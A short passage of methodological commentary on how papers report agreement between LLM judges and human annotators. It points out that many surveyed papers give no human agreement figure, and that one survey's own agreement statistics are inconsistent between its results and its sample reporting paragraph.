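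The survey doesn't record whether the judge and the annotators are measured against the same kind of target, so it can't show how many papers make the mismatched comparison. More than half of the surveyed papers give no human agreement figure to compare a judge with. Where the panel has the typical three members, a z-score would give very little information.

Agreement figures are easy to get wrong, even in a paper about reporting them. Mei and colleagues tested their own annotators on five papers and reported 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions. Their sample paragraph, which they offer as a model for other researchers, gives 73% and 0.54 for the same test.
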